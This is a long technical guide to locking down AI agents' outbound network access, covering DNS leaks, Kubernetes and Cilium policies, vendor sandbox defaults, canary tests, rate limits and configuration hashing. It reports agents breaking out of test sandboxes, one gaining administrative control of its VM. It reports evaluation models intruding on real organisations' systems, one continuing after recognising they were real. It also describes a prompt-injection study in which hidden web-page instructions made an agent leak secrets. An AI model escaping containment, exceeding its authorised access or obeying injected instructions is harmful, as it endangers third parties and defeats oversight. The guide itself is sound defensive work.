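Because a DNS lookup can itself carry data out, a firewall that blocks every web connection but permits DNS still leaves a way out.

The strictest solution is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. simedw describes removing the resolver settings, blocking DNS at the firewall and writing the proxy's address into a local file so that software can still find the proxy. The proxy does all other lookups. It rejects any hostname that resolves to a private address, unless the operator has made an exception, as the retailer does for its mirror. It connects only to the address it has checked. Some software needs an extra setting to stop it from resolving names itself.

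If the agent's software must do its own lookups, the resolver should refuse unlisted names before it passes anything on. Docker's sandboxes use an internal resolver that applies the network policy, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. Vercel also filters lookups with the customer's domain list, but if a policy permits only address ranges and no domains, the sandbox can look up any name, even when all those ranges are private. A customer could write such a policy for an agent that needs one internal database and wrongly assume that the agent could not send data outside.

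E2B's default leaves a similar gap. Its sandboxes can contact 8.8.8.8, Google's public resolver, and the firewall permits all traffic to any resolver on the customer's list. E2B's *Internet access* recommends that customers run their own resolver. Customers can also permit no resolver, and E2B will still look up the addresses of permitted web domains itself and connect the sandbox to them.

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter shows why a product's label is not enough to go on. The service runs code for AI agents, and the retailer might use it to analyse a spreadsheet of late deliveries. AWS documents three network modes:

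- Sandbox mode gives limited access to AWS services, and the interpreter can read and write data in Amazon's storage service, S3.
- Public mode gives access to the public internet.
- VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a network within AWS that the customer controls.

Sandbox mode permits access to S3, although its name might suggest an offline machine. The customer also assigns the interpreter a role that defines which AWS resources it may use, so a reviewer has to check both the role and the network mode. According to the security company BeyondTrust (2026), AWS chose to change its description of Sandbox mode after BeyondTrust reported a DNS outlet, and AWS closed the outlet in April 2026.

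AWS also offers an automatic check for customers who want a private network, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails any interpreter that uses Public or Sandbox mode. An interpreter can pass this check without an allowlist in force. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* presents VPC mode as a way to reach private databases and services. The customer still has to write the firewall and DNS rules for that network.

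### A Kubernetes policy, line by line

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. It groups containers into pods, which operators label so that rules can refer to them. Its standard firewall rule, NetworkPolicy, can permit traffic by pod label, address range and port.

That is enough for the retailer's agent. Its pod needs one outbound rule, for the proxy's pod, and NetworkPolicy can identify the proxy by its label. The proxy has to reach the model company and the ticket company, and NetworkPolicy has no field for their hostnames. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, considers address-based policy insufficient for such services because their addresses change. The paper uses Cilium, a networking add-on for Kubernetes that accepts hostnames. A Cilium policy for the retailer's proxy could look like this:

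```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: proxy-egress
  namespace: support
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: egress-proxy
  egress:
    - toEndpoints:
        - matchLabels:
            k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
            k8s-app: kube-dns
      toPorts:
        - ports:
            - port: "53"
              protocol: ANY
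          rules:
            dns:
              - matchName: model.example
              - matchName: tickets.example
              - matchName: packages.retailer.example
    - toFQDNs:
        - matchName: model.example
        - matchName: tickets.example
      toPorts:
        - ports:
            - port: "443"
              protocol: TCP
    - toCIDR:
        - 10.20.0.15/32
      toPorts:
        - ports:
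            - port: "443"
              protocol: TCP
```

- `apiVersion` and `kind` identify this as a Cilium policy. `metadata` gives its name and the namespace, or section of the cluster, where it applies.
- `endpointSelector` applies the policy to every pod in that namespace with the label `app: egress-proxy`.
- `egress` starts the outbound rules. Once a policy with these rules covers a pod, Cilium refuses any outbound connection that no rule permits.
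- `toEndpoints` and its two labels permit traffic to the cluster's own resolver. Port 53 is the DNS port, and `ANY` covers both UDP and TCP.
- `dns` limits lookups to the three hostnames. Cilium also needs this part of the policy to read the resolver's answers.
- `toFQDNs` permits connections to the two outside services by hostname ("FQDN" stands for fully qualified domain name). Cilium notes which addresses the resolver returned for each name and permits those addresses. The `toPorts` lines below it restrict the connections to port 443.
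- `toCIDR` permits the package mirror by its fixed internal address, again on port 443. The ending `/32` means that one address only.

In Podala Narasimha's own example, the `dns` rule accepts any name, so data can still leave through DNS lookups. The stricter rule above can make some lookups fail, because Kubernetes often makes software try a name with the cluster's internal suffix before the plain name. Cilium will refuse the longer name, and some programs then stop without trying the plain one. The retailer can add a final dot to the hostname in the proxy's settings to skip the suffix.

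Cilium keeps up with changing addresses, but it turns each hostname into a set of addresses, so the policy would also allow connections to another site that shares the ticket system's address. The proxy has to catch that case by checking the hostname and the request.

Kubernetes also combines the permissions of every policy that applies to a pod. If a colleague adds a second policy that permits all traffic from the pod, that traffic is allowed even though the first file is unchanged. A standard NetworkPolicy also has no effect if the cluster's network software does not support it. The retailer therefore needs to review every policy that applies to the pod and test the result.

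The agent must not be able to edit the policies either. Podala Narasimha gives the agent's pod no route to the Kubernetes API server, the service used to change the cluster. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design resists attack.

Google's and Microsoft's managed versions of Kubernetes also offer hostname rules. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's version handles up to 50 addresses per hostname, while Microsoft's is a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod. The retailer's support agent is unlikely to reach either limit.

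### Docker's and Vercel's designs compared

Both companies run each sandbox in a microVM and enforce the network policy outside it, but their defaults differ.

| | Docker, on the user's own machine | Vercel, in its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The user picks a preset before the first run | All outbound traffic allowed |
| Strictest setting | "Locked Down", which blocks even the model company | "deny-all", which also blocks DNS |
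| Enforcement | Proxy on the user's machine | Firewall on Vercel's host machine |
| Name lookups | Internal resolver applies the network policy | Domain list applies, unless the policy permits only address ranges |
| Other protocols | Non-web TCP needs a rule; UDP is off by default; ICMP is always blocked | Postgres over TLS works with domain rules; unencrypted protocols need address rules |

Docker's command-line tool offers the presets "Open", "Balanced" and "Locked Down", with "Balanced" already selected. Docker's *Local policy* describes "Balanced" as default deny with an initial allowlist of AI services, package managers, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. The list includes wildcards such as *.googleapis.com, which Docker warns cover many services besides AI. For the support agent, the retailer should choose "Locked Down" and add its three entries. If the retailer pays for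 central governance, its organisation's rules replace those on each employee's machine.

Docker's defaults have also changed. In a version since replaced, new sandboxes could reach the whole public internet, and the policy blocked only private addresses. The documentation for that version used "allowlist mode" to mean allowing everything except listed destinations, and "denylist mode" to mean the reverse. A company that copied the terms could truthfully report running in allowlist mode with almost no restriction. In Docker's separate cloud service, new accounts now deny all traffic by default, but older accounts keep a default that allows it.

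On Vercel, the retailer has to replace the default policy, ideally when it creates the sandbox, so that the agent never runs without the restriction. An empty policy on Vercel blocks everything, but an empty list of permitted domains in Blaxel's product permits every domain the customer has not forbidden. An address rule that covers the whole internet overrides Vercel's domain rules.

A reviewer can also misread Vercel's path rules. A rule that matches GET requests for tickets selects which requests the firewall will modify, forward or answer. Other requests to the same domain go through unchanged unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them. The retailer would therefore write one rule for reading tickets, another for posting replies, and a final rule that returns error 403 for everything else.

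Customers can replace a policy while the sandbox is running. Vercel applies the new version to the running session before saving it, so if the save fails, the running policy can differ from the saved one. Customers cannot reconstruct the full policy from what Vercel returns when they request it, so the retailer should keep the approved file outside Vercel.

### OpenAI's two independent network layers

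After the July incident, OpenAI announced a research network designed on the assumption that an attacker may already control a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine. The company's August 2026 report describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If the sandbox's rules fail, the cluster's rules should still limit where the traffic can go.

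OpenAI also says additional controls will prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. The July incident somewhat supports putting those boundaries where workloads can't change them. The agent whose direct attempt to reach the internet failed had already gained full administrative control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. If the outbound controls had run only inside that virtual machine, the agent could probably have changed them.

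Because the agents got out through the package service, the new design also covers supporting services, which OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access. For specific tasks, they can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Other controls raise an alert when a workload tries to bypass the restrictions or sends unusual amounts of data, and automated probes regularly test whether the controls work.

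OpenAI has announced these measures, but its report includes no results for them. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot. This happened after the announcement, but the new layers may not yet have covered that training run, so the failure is weak evidence about the design.

The retailer can build a smaller version with the Kubernetes policies as one layer and its cloud provider's firewall as the other. Different administrators should control the two layers, and the agent should hold no credentials for either. If both layers load their entries from the same file, a wrong entry will open both. The retailer can reduce that risk by having the cloud firewall's administrator approve each new destination separately.

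## Testing whether the restriction holds

To check the effective configuration of the retailer's firewalls, proxy and resolver, someone has to send requests from where the agent runs. The test has to include allowed requests that succeed, because a sandbox with no working network would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests.

### A test plan for the support agent

The retailer first sets up a small web server, canary.example, as the destination for requests that should fail. The server is on the public internet but not on the allowlist, and it logs every connection. The retailer also runs the domain's name server, so it can see any DNS lookup that gets out. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a software vendor's guide, recommends one such address on the public internet and another on a private network. It also recommends testing in a disposable sandbox with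 the production policy but no real credentials or customer data, keeping logs outside the sandbox, and having a person who can cut off the network if a test goes wrong.

A script sends the requests and puts a test number in the hostname or path wherever it can. Asking the model to send them would be less reliable because it might not send them or might do something else.

| Request | Expected result | Evidence |
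|---|---|---|
| Agent program asks model.example for a short reply | Succeeds | Proxy entry permitting the POST; the model's reply |
| Agent program reads a test ticket and posts a reply | Succeeds | Two proxy entries; the reply in the ticket |
| Package installer downloads an approved package | Succeeds | Proxy entry with the mirror's hostname; mirror entry with method and path |
| Agent program asks the proxy for canary.example | Fails | Proxy refusal under default deny; nothing at the canary |
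| Agent program connects directly to the canary's IPv4 address, then to its IPv6 address | Fails | A firewall drop for each; nothing at the proxy or canary |
| Agent program sends a public resolver a lookup for a name under canary.example | Fails | Firewall drop on port 53; no query at the canary's name server |
| Agent program asks to delete the test ticket | Fails | Proxy refusal with method and path; the ticket still exists |
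| Agent program contacts 169.254.169.254, the cloud credentials address | Fails | Firewall drop |
| Package installer asks for the test ticket | Fails | Refusal that identifies the installer or its sandbox |
| Package mirror connects to the canary | Fails | Drop or refusal in the log of the mirror's own restriction; nothing at the canary |

If the retailer has turned IPv6 off, that request fails inside the agent's machine, so the firewall doesn't log it. The tester should then record that the machine has no IPv6 address.

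The expected results depend on the policy, so the retailer cannot use another organisation's script unchanged. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial for Google's Kubernetes service, includes a test script that expects a request to the credentials address to fail and a request to Google's public website to succeed. On the retailer's system, if the second request succeeded, the allowlist would not be working.

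### Which control stopped the request

When the request for canary.example fails, the proxy may have refused it, but the canary may also be down, or the script may contain a misspelt hostname or have rejected the proxy's certificate before sending anything. If the cloud provider's firewall also restricts egress, the proxy may have let the request through and the firewall blocked it. In that case no data escaped, but one of the two barriers isn't working, and the failed request looks the same as if the proxy had refused it.

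Error messages are a poor guide to whether an egress restriction is working. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode*, an issue report on its agent platform, describes two outside tools that an agent could not reach from the sandbox. One produced a 403 error from the proxy, and the other timed out. According to the report, users found it hard to tell expected blocks from real faults.

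The tester should contact the canary from an unrestricted machine just before and just after the test to confirm that it is working. The tester should then look for the refusal in the log of the control that should have blocked the request. NVIDIA says OpenShell's log entries for blocked connections include the destination, port, calling program and reason. These details are enough to match an entry to a test. The test passes only if the expected control logged the refusal and the canary logged nothing from the test. If the request failed but no control logged it, the result is unexplained and the tester needs to investigate further.

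Each layer also needs its own test. In the disposable sandbox, the retailer can add canary.example to the proxy's list and leave the cloud firewall alone. The request should now pass the proxy and stop at the cloud firewall. The tester then removes the entry and repeats the original test to confirm that the temporary change is no longer in force.

### Other workloads, restarts and updates

Besides the customer-facing agent, the retailer may run other AI workloads, such as a nightly job that summarises late deliveries, a debugging session with wider permissions, or a copy of the agent on an engineer's laptop. Each needs to be tested with the same forbidden requests, including some sent by a program that the agent has written and started itself.

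According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, GitLab sandboxes flows, its name for automated agent tasks, when they run as jobs on machines called runners. It does not sandbox agents in a code editor or on the command line, or the chat in its web interface. A successful test from a runner therefore doesn't show whether the restriction holds for an agent on a developer's laptop.

The retailer should repeat the tests after every restart, after moving the agent to a new machine, and after updating the container image, the proxy, either firewall or the cluster's network software. It should send the first forbidden request as soon as the sandbox starts, because the sandbox may run briefly before the firewall loads its rules.

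Updates can also break permitted connections. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a change to the default agent configuration that stopped workflows from starting in new and uncustomised projects when the sandbox was on. The new configuration needed WebSocket, a two-way web connection that the sandbox's proxy did not support. Projects with their own agent set-up still worked. Testing permitted requests with the default configuration should have caught this before release.

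The test must also use the real workload's policy. GitLab reads a project's network settings only from the default branch, the main version of its code, so a test of a proposed change uses the old rules until someone merges the change. Docker combines the permissions of all the policies a user selects, so a sandbox with both "Open" and "Balanced" selected can reach every destination that no rule explicitly denies. The launcher also saves the selection for the next sandbox started from the same browser.

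The retailer's script makes only about a dozen requests, so it can run each time a sandbox starts. If any result is wrong, the agent should not start.

### GitLab's sandbox and failing open

A control fails open if it lets traffic through when it is not working. GitLab's agent sandbox was designed to fail open. The sandbox uses a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime to check network requests against a list of permitted domains. That program has to be in the job's container image, and the job has to be able to create isolated areas of the operating system. If either condition was not met, the job ran without the sandbox.

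The network policy then had no effect, and the agent could contact anything the runner could. The only sign was a warning in the job's log, as GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains. GitLab designed it this way so that work could continue when the sandbox is unavailable, but a developer whose task finishes normally has little reason to read the log. Tests of permitted requests would still have passed, whereas a single request to a canary would have exposed the problem.

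GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With the setting on, a job fails if it cannot start the sandbox. With it off, the job runs unprotected, as before. The owner of a top-level group of projects or the administrator of a privately run GitLab installation can turn it on. It then applies to every project in that group or installation, and projects cannot turn it off in their configuration files.

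According to its documentation, GitLab cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or set-up script, even with the setting on. The job checks for a command named "srt", which starts the sandbox, and these projects control which program has that name. A reviewer who sees that the setting is on should therefore ask which projects use custom images or scripts. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab advises restricting outbound traffic with a firewall on the runner or a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy. That restriction would also cover a project with a substitute "srt" command, provided the job cannot change the firewall or policy.

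The retailer should cause similar failures on purpose. When a tester stops the proxy, the agent should lose every connection. When a tester prevents the firewall rules from loading, the agent should not start.

### The open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

An untested assumption about internet access led to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which models had to find hidden information on a fictional network. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but their machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models reached real organisations' systems, mostly treated them as part of the exercise, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations'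 systems.

Anthropic began reviewing evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April, so neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them for roughly three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not detected the activity either.

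The internet connection was open, so the models did not have to bypass any restriction. A single request to a test server could have revealed this before the first run. Anthropic lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including validating every internet path, monitoring in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network logs more closely.

Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, which can easily miss something this rare. If a reviewer had picked one run in ten at random, the chance of missing all six runs would have been 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. A connection test before each evaluation avoids this problem because it can detect an open connection even if the model never uses it.

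The sentence in the prompt restricted nothing, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached real systems, while Claude Mythos 5 considered that they might be real but convinced itself they were not. The third, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that these runs were not a controlled comparison, but they are still a good reason not to count a model's judgement as a network barrier.

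In July, Anthropic announced more continuous monitoring of transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its vendors. A month later, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

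- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to get out, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The prompt phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
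- A monitor follows the run in real time, ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope, and alerts a person.

Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. It found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach a forbidden outside resource. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These are the company's own findings, and at the end of August it was still planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

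The new practices do not apply to customers, such as the retailer, who use models with the usual safeguards. The check before each run takes little enough effort that the retailer could adopt it anyway.

### What a correctly enforced list still permits

Even if every test passes, the agent can still send data to an approved destination, for example by copying one customer's address into another customer's ticket. Docker gives a similar warning about its domain filter, which did not inspect the content of traffic in the version described.

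The risk grows as the allowlist gets longer. GitLab offers an optional set of more than 100 recommended domains for its sandbox, including GitHub, public package registries and a wildcard for Amazon's storage service. GitLab warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out, and leaves the set off by default.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small agent leaked data and which defences stopped it. The researchers ran the agent on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and placed invented secrets in the text the model could see. In each run, a user asked for a summary of a web page, which the agent's software fetched automatically. The page contained hidden instructions to send the secrets to the researchers' server.

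The researchers hid the instructions in four parts of the page, used direct links or redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted their server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent). It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked normal, so someone who checked only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

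Asking for the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the instructions asked for the whole secret. The paper's more detailed leak figures for the split attack are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Lan and colleagues report a leak in the first request in 26.3 per cent of runs, but a leak in the first three requests in only 15.8 per cent, which should be at least as high.

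The researchers then tried several defences against one form of the attack, again with 30 runs each. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
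| Filter for suspicious domains and paths | 25 | 0 |

The prompt-level defences reduced the number of requests the model attempted but blocked none of those it did attempt. The allowlist did not change the model's behaviour, but it blocked all 30 requests. This result was almost certain because the researchers had deliberately chosen a server that was clearly outside the list. The experiment is good evidence that an allowlist works when a model follows hostile text, but it did not test an attacker who sends data through an approved site. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use a compromised legitimate site or an open redirect, which is a link on a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere.

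Two filters that inspected request content also let nothing out, but those results are puzzling. With one of them active, the agent made no attempts. The researchers suggest that the model avoided suspicious data because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it would have known about it.

The leak rates probably do not apply to the retailer. The set-up favoured the attacker, with a short system prompt and secrets in plain view. It also used only one small model. The researchers argue that larger models might follow hidden instructions more faithfully, but they did not test any.

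### Limits on volume

The retailer can also limit the rate at which the agent sends data to each approved destination. The minimum time to send a given amount of data to a destination is then its size divided by the permitted rate.

Suppose the agent normally sends 4 megabytes (MB) a day to the ticket system, and the retailer sets a daily limit of 5 MB. The retailer has 200,000 customer records of 500 bytes each, or 100 MB in total. An attacker who used the whole allowance would need 100 ÷ 5 = 20 days to send out every record. Assuming the attacker can use all 5 MB is the safe choice, because a hijacked agent could stop doing its normal work.

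| Data | Size | Shortest time at 5 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's record | 500 bytes | A single reply |
| All customer records | 100 MB | 20 days |
| All customer records, compressed to a fifth | 20 MB | 4 days |
| A large model's weights | 1 terabyte (1,000,000 MB) | About 548 years |

A volume limit protects huge files very well but does not protect a password or a single address. For the customer records, it gives the retailer 4 to 20 days to notice the transfer, which helps only if someone investigates unusual traffic during that time.

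*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an attacker who hides a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in its ordinary answers. A company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day could lose a one-terabyte model in about a day. It cannot cut the traffic, because customers are paying for the answers. The proposed defence recomputes answers on a separate server and flags text that the model was unlikely to produce. In the paper's tests, this left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to hide data in, so the theft would take more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the model may have lost much of its value by then. Customers' home addresses stay current for longer, so slowing a leak helps the retailer less.

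The retailer needs a separate limit for each destination. Each request to the model endpoint repeats much of the conversation, so the agent might send 200 MB a day there. A limit of 250 MB a day would leave room for that work, but all the customer records could pass through it in under ten hours. The limit also has to cover all sandboxes together, because ten sandboxes with a limit of 5 MB a day each could send the full set to the ticket system in two days. Lan and colleagues suggest a limit for each session, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the data over many sessions.

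The proxy should count web addresses and headers toward the 5 MB limit as well as message bodies, since a GET request can carry data in its path. The retailer can test the limit by posting dummy text to a test ticket until the total passes 5 MB. The proxy should then refuse the next reply and log the limit as the reason.

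## Recording the approved configuration as a hash

Once the allowlist passes its tests, the retailer needs a record of the exact configuration it tested, so it can later check whether the agent still runs under the same settings. AWS advises customers to decide first which copy of the configuration is authoritative. If the approved settings exist only in a wiki or an engineer's command history, a drift check has nothing to compare against.

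The retailer can make the record in seven steps:

1. List the fields that affect what the agent does or what controls it.
2. Resolve included files, default values and overrides.
3. Remove fields that vary even when nobody has changed the configuration.
4. Write the result in canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing a configuration.
5. Hash it.
6. Have an authorised person sign the hash.
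7. Store the signed hash where the deployed system cannot change it.

### Which fields to include

The hash should include any field in the retailer's configuration that, if changed, could alter the agent's behaviour or weaken a control. This applies to all seven parts of the configuration, from the model identifier to the runtime flags. It also covers some text that looks like documentation, such as the tool descriptions the model reads when it decides which tool to call.

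Published checklists help find forgotten settings. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the software around a model into eight components. Two that are easy to overlook are the rules for what the model sees and remembers, and the handling of retries and timeouts. In a test cited in the paper, the same model scored 2 per cent on 50 programming tasks with one company's surrounding software and 12 per cent with another's. Differences in computing effort may explain some of that gap, but the gap is large enough to justify recording these settings. Dutta and Moharir also list how long an agent keeps data, which events it logs and whether it has an emergency stop.

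The retailer then has to choose whether to list the fields to include in the hash or the fields to leave out. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source agent-governance software that hashes an explicit list of fields. An auditor can see from the list exactly what the hash covers, but if a software upgrade introduces a new setting, the hash won't cover it until someone adds it to the list.

GitHub eventually made the opposite choice for its agent workflows, which keep their settings in a block at the top of a text file. The *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) originally selected named fields, including network permissions, but the running code hashes the whole block, and GitHub officially adopted that approach in May 2026. The hash therefore covers new settings from the start, but it also changes when someone edits a comment. It doesn't cover the rest of the file, including any instructions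 to the agent.

For the support agent, it is safer to hash every field except a short list of volatile ones, such as start times, request counters and machine names. A false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check, but nobody may notice that a field is missing from the hash until after an incident.

### Includes, defaults and overrides

The retailer's network policy might import a shared file of destinations allowed across the company. If the retailer hashed only the main file, someone could add a destination to the shared file without changing the hash. The retailer should merge the files the same way as the software that reads them, then hash the result.

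Those rules can be intricate. GitHub's software reads the main file, then the files it imports, then the files those import. It counts a file only once, even if two others import it. In the original design, some settings from an imported file replace earlier ones, while others, including network permissions, merge with them.

A hash of an operator's configuration file doesn't cover default values that the file leaves out. If a later version of the software changed one of those defaults, the hash would stay the same. In the agent program OpenClaw, for example, an operator can forbid the program's gateway from accepting connections from other machines but leave out the setting that controls where it listens. OpenClaw's *Author a policy file* explains that leaving it out means accepting the default, and recommends setting the value explicitly. Writing out every default avoids this problem.

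The retailer should also record the versions of the proxy and firewall software, because an upgrade can change how they interpret a rule. GitHub's specification includes the versions of its compiler, firewall and tool gateway in the data it hashes, although its published test inputs don't contain any versions. GitHub warns that an upgrade will make every workflow look out of date until someone recompiles it. The retailer can avoid most of these false alarms by approving a new baseline with each upgrade.

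Finally, the retailer applies any environment variables that override the files. It records the container image's hash rather than a label such as "latest", because someone can move a label to a different image.

### Canonical form and RFC 8785

JSON is a common text format for settings, in which each value has a name called a key. These two entries mean the same thing:

```json
{"host": "tickets.example", "port": 443}
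{"port":443,"host":"tickets.example"}
```

They contain different characters, so their hashes are unrelated. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form that removes such differences:

| Aspect | Rule in RFC 8785 |
|---|---|
| Key order | Sort the keys at every level by their characters' numeric codes |
| Whitespace | Remove it, except inside text values |
| Numbers | Use one spelling, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002 |
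| Special characters | Use one spelling, so that the code \u20ac becomes € |
| Lists | Keep the items in their original order |
| Final output | Encode the text as UTF-8 bytes |

RFC 8785 is an informational document and not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

It also forbids input in which an object has two keys with the same name, because one program might read the first value and another the last. If duplicates were allowed, a file containing both `"default": "deny"` and `"default": "allow"` could pass review and still open the network.

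Changes to large numbers can also go undetected. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become 9007199254740992, so switching from one account to the other would not change the hash. RFC 8785 requires designers to write such numbers as text.

Several decisions remain for the designer:

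- **List order.** The order of destinations in the retailer's allowlist has no effect, so the retailer should sort them before hashing. The order of firewall rules often does matter, because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. If a rule that allows everything moves above one that blocks an address, the block stops working. That list has to keep its order.
- **Equivalent values.** Tickets.example and tickets.example are the same hostname, but they give different hashes. So do the number 443 and the text "443", or a missing setting and an empty one. Even an accented letter can have two encodings that look identical, and RFC 8785 deliberately leaves both as they are.
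- **Dates.** A program that converts a date into its own internal format and back may add ".000" to the seconds. Rundgren and colleagues give this example and advise treating dates as plain text until after hashing.
- **Other file formats.** The retailer's policies are in YAML, which it has to convert to JSON first. Some YAML programs read an unquoted "no" as the logical value false and others as a word, so the conversion should use the same parser as the running software.
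- **The hash function.** SHA-256 is a sound choice. The software company Sanity uses FNV-1a, a much faster function, to notice when a definition has changed. Sanity describes it as good enough for honest changes but not as a seal against tampering.

### Three edits to the retailer's network policy

A simplified version of the network policy, without methods, calling programs or expiry dates, could look like this:

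```json
{
  "default": "deny",
  "last_deployed": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
  "destinations": [
    {"host": "tickets.example", "port": 443},
    {"host": "model.example", "port": 443},
    {"host": "packages.retailer.example", "port": 443}
  ]
}
```

The retailer removes "last_deployed", sorts the destinations by hostname and applies RFC 8785. The result is a single line, shown here on three:

```text
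{"default":"deny","destinations":[{"host":"model.example","port":443},
{"host":"packages.retailer.example","port":443},
{"host":"tickets.example","port":443}]}
```

Its SHA-256 hash is 64 hexadecimal characters long. In the table below, HASH-A and HASH-B are placeholders for two such values.

| Edit | Effect on the canonical form | Hash | Should the hash change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the approved policy) | – | HASH-A | – |
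| An engineer writes "port" before "host" | None, because RFC 8785 sorts the keys | HASH-A | No |
| An engineer adds analytics.example | The list has a fourth destination | HASH-B | Yes |
| A new deployment updates "last_deployed" | None, because the retailer removes the field | HASH-A | No |

The hash has to change when someone adds a destination, even for a good reason. The retailer then reviews the new entry and either removes it or approves a new baseline. If the retailer had left "last_deployed" in the hashed data, every deployment would produce a new hash, and staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

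Expiry dates aren't volatile and belong in the hash. The retailer's full policy gives the package mirror an expiry date of 31 January 2027. If an engineer changed the year to 2028, the agent would have access for another year.

### One hash or one per component

With a single hash for the whole configuration, a mismatch shows only that something has changed. The retailer can find out more by hashing each component separately and then combining the results into a root hash:

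root = H(h1 || h2 || ... || hn)

Here H is the hash function, h1 to hn are the component hashes, and || means writing them one after another. The order has to be fixed, because swapping two component hashes gives a different root. If the network policy changes, the retailer sees this:

| Component | Approved | Found later |
|---|---|---|
| h1: model identifier | MODEL-1 | MODEL-1 |
| h2: system prompt | PROMPT-1 | PROMPT-1 |
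| h3: tools | TOOLS-1 | TOOLS-1 |
| h4: permissions | PERMISSIONS-1 | PERMISSIONS-1 |
| h5: network policy | NETWORK-1 | NETWORK-2 |
| h6: container image | IMAGE-1 | IMAGE-1 |
| h7: runtime flags | FLAGS-1 | FLAGS-1 |
| Root | ROOT-1 | ROOT-2 |

The alert can go straight to whoever is responsible for the network policy. The source file *agent spec.rs*, from a small software project, has a similar layout, with separate hashes for an agent's prompts, tools, configuration and workflow graph, and one for the whole specification.

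Related controls are worth recording separately. Gertler and colleagues point out that permissions and sandboxing can fail independently, since an agent can misuse a permission inside an intact sandbox. If a single "security" component covered both, it would not show which one had changed.

Component hashes are less useful to someone who has the full text of both versions. For example, KYA looks up the approved definition by its hash and lists the fields that differ from the current definition. The retailer can do the same internally. A component hash shows only which component changed, so an engineer still needs the text to see which destination is new.

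More importantly, the retailer can show an outsider one component without revealing the rest. It could give the ticket company the network policy and the hashes of the other six components. The ticket company would hash the policy, compute the root and compare it with the signed value. It could then confirm that the policy belongs to the signed baseline without seeing the system prompt.

The retailer still has to approve the root hash as well as the component hashes. Reviewers might have approved a refund tool with a strict permission file in one release, and a looser permission file without that tool in another. If a deployment combined the refund tool with the looser file, each component hash would be on the approved list, but nobody would have approved the combination.

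### Passwords and other guessable values

A hash does not hide a setting with few possible values. If the retailer's configuration contained a six-digit access code, someone who knew the other settings could use an ordinary computer to try all 1,000,000 codes in seconds and find the one that gave the published hash. A long random key is safe from such guessing, but including it would change the hash every time the retailer replaced the key.

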